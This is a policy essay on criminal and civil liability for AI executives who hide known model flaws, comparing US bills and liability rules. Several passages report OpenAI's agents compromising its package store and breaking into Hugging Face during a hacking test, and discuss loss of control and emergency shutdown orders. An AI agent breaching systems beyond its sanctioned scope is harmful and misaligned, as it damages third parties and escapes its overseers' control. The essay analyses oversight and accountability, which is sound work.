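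Personal liability may deter good people from taking risky posts. After India increased directors' personal liability in 2013, Lakshmi Naaraayanan and Kasper Nielsen found that independent directors became more likely to leave companies facing a high risk of lawsuits or regulatory action, which are the companies that most need them. In a 2024 survey by the security company BlackFog, 70% of security leaders said that cases like Sullivan's had worsened their opinion of the job. Such surveys are better evidence of irritation than of resignations, and BlackFog, as a software vendor, has a commercial interest in publishing them.

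### Which findings apply to AI companies

The Korean results are averages over many thousands of workplaces, while the strictest frontier AI rules cover only a handful of companies. No statistical study could reliably show whether a new penalty had changed the behaviour of ten firms. But one prosecution might get everyone's attention. The judge in the Gree case thought other executives would probably hear of the sentences from their lawyers, and news of a sentence would be even more likely to spread in an industry whose leaders all know one another. Resignations would also matter more, because few people have run safety testing at a frontier developer.

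Court cases are too slow to influence any one model. Loh and Chu went to prison nearly 13 years after they received the video. The Aricell case was quicker, but it took more than two years to reach a final ruling, and AI developers release several models in that time. A threat of prosecution can therefore work only if executives take it seriously before anyone has been convicted. Researchers found no effect on deaths in Korea during the two years before the courts had done much.

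The workplace cases are a poor guide to AI cases because causation is less certain with AI. When a battery factory burns down, everyone knows where the victims worked and who ran the company. It is much harder for a prosecutor to prove that a chatbot caused a suicide. The Peanut Corporation and Gree cases are better guides, because prosecutors had to prove what the executives knew and hid, but did not have to connect them to a particular death. However, in the Gree case, Loh and Chu had broken a federal duty to report the defect, and no American frontier AI law requires a company to report the chatbot's 3%.

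It would also be hard to tell whether punishing AI executives worked. Korea can count workplace deaths every quarter because employers can seldom hide them. Nobody has a comparable count of people harmed by chatbots, and if reported incidents rose after a chief executive went to prison, the reason might only be that frightened companies were reporting more honestly.

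## What rules would join disclosure to personal liability, and what are the objections?

None of the main federal bills would expressly punish an executive for hiding a known flaw. The FRONTIER Act comes closest, because it would make developers send safety reports to the US Commerce Department, and lying to a federal agency is already a crime. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would create criminal liability when AI agents hack other people's computers, but it is not known to require any disclosure.

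### Hacking by AI agents

Hawley, a Republican, and Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. It would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, according to 葉's *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (2026). A developer would face criminal and civil liability if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack, and had failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. Users who deploy agents recklessly would also be liable, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

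Reports differ on whether the senators have formally introduced the bill. Graham (2026) wrote in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that they had. A day later, LaCasse wrote in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that they had announced plans to do so. Hawley's press release, which Targeted News Service carried, used only the word "announced".

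葉 reports that Murphy wants the bill to punish executives as well as companies, possibly with jail. Whether the bill would apply to executives depends on how it defines a developer. If only a company can be a developer, prosecutors would have to show that the executive took part in the company's offence.

The mental state required for liability also matters. Hawley told a Senate hearing that companies should be responsible for products made "in a reckless kind of way", but "should have known" is normally a standard for negligence. Federal law seldom imprisons people for negligence, though it allows up to a year in prison for negligently polluting a river.

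OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability, so OpenAI plainly knew they might be able to break into systems. Under the bill, the argument would be over whether OpenAI's safeguards were reasonable, especially after it resumed testing on 7 July. Prosecutors could not use the bill to charge anyone for that breach, because the Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws. But in a similar future case, they would no longer have to show that someone at the company wanted the agents to break in.

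Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm told the hearing that proving intent could be a problem because legislators wrote that requirement for human perpetrators. LaCasse reports that Ohm suggested letting victims of agents' attacks sue under the hacking law and imposing strict liability for deaths or serious injuries.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, proposed the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. It had five original cosponsors, including the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Trahan proposed revisions on 19 November, so the terms described here, from the July text, may change.

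The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish a report on each new model, including the results of any catastrophic risk assessments. The developer could not knowingly convey "a false impression" about those results, which might prohibit a vague sentence even if it is literally true. A developer that redacted its report would have to send the full version to the Commerce Department, whereas California lets the company keep the full version.

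Developers would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Unlike SB 53, the bill counts any loss of control of a model as an incident, even if nobody gets hurt. OpenAI's staff discovered on 5 July that agents had compromised its package store. The bill does not define loss of control, but if this was one, the report would have been due by 8 July, when the agents were only beginning the activity that led to Hugging Face.

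The largest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to hire a licensed outside verifier. The verifier would check whether a company followed its own rules, as an Illinois auditor does, and also judge whether those rules were good enough. The test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The verifier would report at least every six months, and its lead partner would have to certify that the report was accurate and left out nothing material.

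No officer of the AI company would have to sign anything similar. The verifier would also be immune from most lawsuits after a catastrophe, unless victims could prove wilful misconduct that led to death or serious injury. The one person who vouches for the evidence would therefore risk little from a careless mistake beyond losing the firm's licence.

Breaking the reporting rules could cost a company up to $1 million per violation per day, so hiding a required result for a year could cost $365 million. The bill sets no penalty for an executive who hid it.

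The Secretary of Commerce could issue an emergency order suspending or restricting a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Anyone, including an executive, who wilfully broke the order or wilfully directed someone else to break it could get up to 10 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. An executive who hid a flaw in the model before the order, then obeyed it, would not have committed this offence.

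But existing law would fill part of the gap. Companies would send incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use to the Commerce Department, and an executive who knowingly put a false figure in one of them could face up to five years in prison. Prosecutors would also have a stronger case against an executive who schemed to hide an incident by staying silent, because the law would now impose a duty to speak. That duty would fall on the company, though, so a court would have to decide whether the executive shared it.

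None of this would reveal the chatbot's 3% figure, because this bill also does not count self-harm in separate conversations as a catastrophic risk. States could still protect minors from content that promotes self-harm, and families could still sue for negligence. But the bill would displace much of SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws, because it would bar states from imposing their own duties on developers to disclose, audit or report catastrophic risks.

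The July text would immediately stop states from enforcing those duties but would give developers up to a year to publish their federal safety frameworks. One supporter quoted by Capitol Releases wants the state laws to stay in force until the federal replacements are ready.

A narrower bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Homeland Security Department order companies to take emergency action against dangerous models, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from Representative Ted Lieu's office. The maximum fine would be $20 million a day, according to Katie Couric Media's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI "Kill Switch" Bill After OpenAI Security Scare*.

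### Bills that would help victims sue

The AI LEAD Act, which Senator Josh Hawley and the Illinois Democrat Dick Durbin introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products. *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025), from Hawley's office, presents it as a way to sue companies. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*, injured people could bring federal claims over defective design, failure to warn or broken promises about a product. Some claims would require proof of carelessness, while others would involve strict liability, which doesn't require it.

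This would help the family of a user who died, because they would no longer have to argue over whether a chatbot is a product. The bill would also give the company a reason to disclose the 3%, since a clear warning could help it defend against a failure-to-warn claim. The chief executive would probably not be liable under the bill merely for reading the memo.

The bill would apply to any lawsuit filed after it became law, even if the harm happened earlier, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section*. Barnes & Thornburg warn that this raises questions of fairness. A company cannot go back and add a warning to a product it has already released.

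Trahan has put disclosure and liability in separate bills. She cosponsored the FRONTIER Act, and on 7 October she published a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). This could help victims like Hugging Face, which had not bought the models that attacked it.

Another Senate draft, from Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, would allow claims for negligence, strict liability and broken warranties while displacing state AI rules, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*. The GUARD Act would make it a crime for companies to make AI for minors that solicits or produces sexual content, according to *Hawley Introduces Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots with Parents, Colleagues* (2025), from Senator Josh Hawley's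 office. As introduced in October 2025, the bill would also make it an offence to offer a chatbot that encourages suicide, self-injury or imminent violence. That offence could cover the chatbot in the example.

The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, has drafted a bill for legislators to adopt that would make frontier developers strictly liable for all catastrophic harm their models cause. Victims would not have to prove that the model was defective, and a company could not defend itself by arguing that the model had acted on its own. A second draft bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would declare frontier models to be products under a state's product liability law.

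| Proposal | Does it reach individuals? | Mental state | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI Agent Accountability Act** | Murphy wants it to; depends on the definition of a developer | Developers: knew or should have known. Users: recklessness | None reported |
| **FRONTIER Act** | Yes, for defying an emergency order | Wilfulness | Results on catastrophic risks; incidents within 72 hours; audits |
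| **AI LEAD Act** | Aimed at companies | Negligence or none, depending on the claim | Adequate warnings |
| **Model bill on strict liability** | Aimed at companies | None | None needed to bring a claim |

### Prospects in the new Congress

Any bill that has not become law by 3 January 2027 dies when the new Congress begins and must be reintroduced. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by 17 September. ModernAction's *AI LEAD Act* lists no action on that bill since the Senate referred it to the Judiciary Committee in September 2025. Durbin, the bill's lead Democrat, is retiring in January.

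Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Hawley and the Connecticut Democrat Richard Blumenthal have pressed congressional leaders for a vote on another bill. It would have the Energy Department test advanced models, so officials could find some flaws themselves. In October, Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published her own framework for catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

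President Trump can veto any of these bills, and he has promised not to limit AI development. Roll Call reported that most of Hawley's fellow Republicans at the September hearing were more worried about falling behind China. The FRONTIER Act probably has the best chance of passing, because it has a Republican sponsor and offers companies a single national set of rules in return for more disclosure. Prison for executives is much less likely to pass, except perhaps for those who defy an emergency order.

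Representative Ro Khanna and the economist Dean Baker have also called for criminal penalties. Any bill imposing them would have to define the crime and what an executive must have known to be guilty of it.

### Four ways to hold someone responsible

Suppose a law required developers to report serious test results, including results on self-harm, to a regulator. The chatbot's developer leaves out the 3% figure and launches, and a user dies. The legal consequences depend on which of four rules the legislators chose to enforce the duty.

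Under a **certification** rule, a named officer signs a statement that the report is complete. If the chief executive had read the memo and signed anyway, the statement would be false, and prosecutors could prove it with the two documents. If the safety lead had softened the memo to "in line with earlier models", the chief executive could sign honestly, unless the statement also had to say that the chief executive had made reasonable inquiries.

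A **concealment offence** would punish anyone who knows of a reportable flaw, has authority to report it and deliberately keeps it from the regulator. Prosecutors would have to show that the chief executive knew about the flaw and knew it had not been reported. They would not need a signature or proof that the chatbot caused the death. The executives of Gree USA went to prison for a similar offence, failing to report dehumidifiers that caught fire.

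A **senior manager duty**, like the one for British bank managers, would make one person, named in advance, responsible for taking reasonable steps to find and report serious flaws. A memo that played down a flaw would protect this person from liability only if they had good reason to trust it.

**Strict liability for the company** would not depend on what anyone knew. The company would pay if the family could show that the chatbot had caused the death, and the chief executive would lose money only as a shareholder or if the board cut their pay. The Future of Life Institute's strict liability bill would not apply to this case, because it covers only catastrophic harm.

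This table compares the rules in three versions of the case. In the last, the company never tested for self-harm at all.

| Rule | Executive reads "3%" | Executive reads a softened memo | Nobody runs the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Certification** | Chief executive signed a false statement | Chief executive probably safe; safety lead at risk if they signed too | Statement is true, unless it must list required tests |
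| **Concealment offence** | Chief executive guilty if they deliberately withheld it | Safety lead may be guilty | Nobody guilty |
| **Senior manager duty** | Manager liable for not reporting it | Manager liable if they should have checked | Manager liable if a reasonable developer would have tested |
| **Company strict liability** | Company pays | Company pays | Company pays |

Strict liability does not reveal the flaw to anyone before the user dies, although it looks best in the table. The other three rules can apply before the chatbot harms anyone, but only if somebody finds out about the missing result, for example through a whistleblower, an inspection or a rule that lets regulators demand the original test records.

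The rules would work better together. Company liability gives a developer a reason to fix flaws, and a senior manager duty covers leaders who fail to ask about them. A concealment offence could then apply only to people who deliberately hide what they know, so that an honest mistake would not lead to prison. Certification would mainly make it easier to prove what they knew. The *AI Liability Report* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, also calls for more work on combining different kinds of liability for AI agents.

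### Is it enough to make the company pay?

Many economists would make the company liable first. If it has to pay for harm, its owners have a reason to dismiss careless managers, cut their bonuses or hire better ones. The owners also know more about the company than a prosecutor does, and can weigh a product's benefits against its risks without having to prove a crime.

This fails when the possible harm exceeds the company's assets. Suppose a company is worth $10 billion, and releasing its model now carries a 1% chance of causing $200 billion of harm. Waiting for a fix would cost $500 million. The expected harm is 0.01 × $200 billion = $2 billion, so the company ought to wait. But its owners can lose only the $10 billion, so their expected loss from releasing the model is 0.01 × $10 billion = $100 million. Releasing it now leaves them $400 million better off on average, and they might well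 dismiss a manager who insisted on waiting.

With these numbers, the owners would prefer to wait only if the company were worth more than $50 billion. The leading AI companies are worth far more than that, but their value depends on future profits that might disappear after a disaster. A pandemic caused by an engineered virus could also cost more than any company is worth. Compulsory insurance would help, because an insurer could charge more for a risky launch, but insurers usually cap what they will pay.

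No executive could pay $200 billion either, so personal damages would not solve this problem. A penalty for hiding the 1% risk might, because prosecutors could impose it before any disaster and it would not depend on the size of the harm. Prison also threatens an executive whose company is close to bankruptcy and has little left to lose.

Owners also cannot punish a manager for a flaw they have not heard about, and some cannot punish the manager at all. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, so its other shareholders cannot remove him. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argued in 1993 that it can make sense for the state to punish employees as well as companies, because a company can do little worse to an employee than dismiss them.

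### Punishing the safety team

People who look for flaws are the most likely to leave evidence of what they knew. A tester writes down the 3% figure and a safety lead signs the memo, but the chief executive may give the go-ahead in a meeting where nobody takes notes. Prosecutors who need proof of knowledge may therefore charge the safety lead, much as Boeing's technical pilot was the only person charged over the 737 MAX.

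A law can reduce this danger by tying liability to the power to stop a release, and by protecting anyone who reported the flaw to a superior in writing. The tester would then have good reason to send a blunt memo, and the safety lead to pass it on. A safety lead who softened the memo under pressure would still be at risk. That seems fair if they meant to hide the flaw, but less so if the chief executive had asked them to.

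Prosecutors could also offer immunity to the first person who reveals the concealment, as they do in price-fixing cases, since hiding a test result usually takes several people. The offer should exclude whoever ordered the concealment, or a chief executive who ordered it could gain immunity by reporting it before the safety lead does.

### Leaders who would rather not know

If a crime requires knowledge, executives have a reason to avoid learning about flaws. American courts already treat some deliberate ignorance as knowledge. Under the usual test, which the Supreme Court described in 2011, a person must believe that a fact is highly likely to be true and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. A chief executive who expected bad numbers on self-harm and told staff not to send them might meet that test, but one who was too busy to ask would not.

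The senior manager duty deals better with an executive who was too busy to learn about a flaw, because ignorance is no defence if reasonable steps would have revealed it. Imprisoning someone for failing to take those steps would be harsh, but a fine or a ban from running another AI company is easier to justify.

Staff may also write less down. This is a serious objection to punishing the flaw itself, since every candid memo then becomes evidence. The objection is weaker against punishing concealment, because a candid memo passed to the regulator is the best proof that nobody hid anything. But the company could still be sued for negligence over the death, so its lawyers would continue to worry about what testers write.

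Another objection is that the Fifth Amendment protects individuals from having to incriminate themselves, so an executive might refuse to file a report that amounted to confessing to a crime. The duty to report should therefore fall on the company, which has no such right, and releasing a flawed product should not by itself be a crime, so that an executive could report the flaw without confessing to one.

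### Lost talent and late products

Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argued that two of Hawley's earlier AI bills, including the AI LEAD Act, would set back American AI and the economy. Delay can do harm. If a chatbot prevents ten suicides a month and its flaw causes one, withholding it for a month to fix the flaw results in nine more deaths than releasing it. An executive who could go to prison for the one death, but would get little credit for the ten lives saved, might still withhold it.

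AI companies usually have the opposite incentive, because founders can make billions by launching first. But the objection is a good reason to punish concealment instead of bad outcomes. An executive who thought the chatbot did more good than harm could launch it, report the 3% and warn users. The only delay would be writing the report.

Good candidates may still turn down the job of named manager, and India's experience with directors' liability suggests that some would. The law could deter fewer of them by covering only one or two posts at each company and by letting the company pay the manager's legal costs unless a court finds deliberate wrongdoing. Losing candidates who would take the job only if they could safely hide test results would do little harm.

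### Vague rules for unpredictable systems

Nobody can promise that an AI model will never behave badly, and the proposed standards are often loose. The AI LEAD Act would allow claims over a "manifestly unreasonable" design without defining the phrase, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. Civil courts often work out what a word like "reasonable" means as cases arise, but criminal law has to be clearer. Courts can strike down an offence so vague that ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids.

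Even if a model is unpredictable, a law can clearly forbid a chief executive who has read a memo giving its failure rate from hiding that figure from the regulator. Deciding which results count as serious is harder. A regulator could make developers report any failure rate of 1% or more on a listed test, but a company could then try to get under the threshold.

The easiest way for a company to avoid finding a flaw it must disclose would be to run a smaller test. If the true failure rate is 3%, a test of 100 conversations has about a 5% chance of finding no failures (0.97¹⁰⁰), while a test of 20 has about a 54% chance. The regulator would need to set a minimum number of conversations, and perhaps check how the company chose them. Criminal penalties could apply to breaches of these precise rules, and civil fines to breaches of broader duties.

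### Political prosecutions

A government could use these powers to punish companies it dislikes. The FRONTIER Act would give the Secretary of Commerce, a political appointee, power to shut down a model before any court had reviewed the decision. A first, provisional order could last up to 45 days, during which courts could hear only certain constitutional challenges. An executive who defied the order could face up to 10 years in prison.

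Even after a final order, the developer would have to challenge it separately in a federal court in Washington. The developer could not dispute the order's validity in an enforcement case or, apparently, in a criminal trial. The Supreme Court accepted a similar arrangement in a 1944 case about wartime price controls.

The bill does contain some safeguards. The developer could demand a hearing and get a decision within 30 days, and the Secretary would have to notify Congress of any order within three days. A final order would lapse after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding. The bill would also prevent other officials, including the president, from restricting a model on the same grounds by other means. Letting a judge review provisional orders within a few days would make the bill considerably safer.

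State prosecutors could abuse broad laws too. Forkast describes a Florida proposal to apply the state's law on aiding and abetting crimes to people who own, control, distribute or profit from AI systems. If the law covered all of them, an elected attorney general could choose whom to prosecute from a very large group.

Presidential pardons can also protect executives. In March 2025 Trump pardoned Trevor Milton, the founder of the truck company Nikola, whom a jury had convicted of misleading investors. A president can pardon any federal crime, so a concealment offence might not deter an executive with friends in the White House. A pardon is less likely to stop lawsuits by injured people, because it does not cancel a company's liability to its victims.

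### Free speech and compelled reports

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak as well as its power to silence them. Since a 1985 Supreme Court case about a lawyer's advertising, courts have generally let governments require companies to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about their goods or services, if the requirement is reasonable and not too burdensome. Courts are much more suspicious of laws that make a company give an opinion.

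In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled on free-speech grounds that California probably could not make websites assess how their designs might expose children to harmful material. On the same grounds, it sided with X against a California law that made social networks report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. The first ruling is the more worrying precedent for AI, because it suggests that a reporting rule may be struck down even if the reports go only to the state, on request, and not to the public.

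A chatbot developer could argue that whether a reply "encourages self-harm" is also a matter of opinion. The state would have a stronger case if it required the company to report the number of failures and the test method, for example, that it ran 100 conversations, graded them against a stated rubric, and 3 failed. The company would then be reporting the result of a test it had already run, much as a carmaker reports a crash test, and would not have to say that the chatbot was dangerous or agree with the state about what counts as harm.

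A rule requiring disclosure of results on biological weapons or hacking should be easier to defend, because those results concern what a model can do more than which ideas it expresses. A rule that made the chief executive declare a model "safe" would be harder to defend and give the public less information than the 3% figure.
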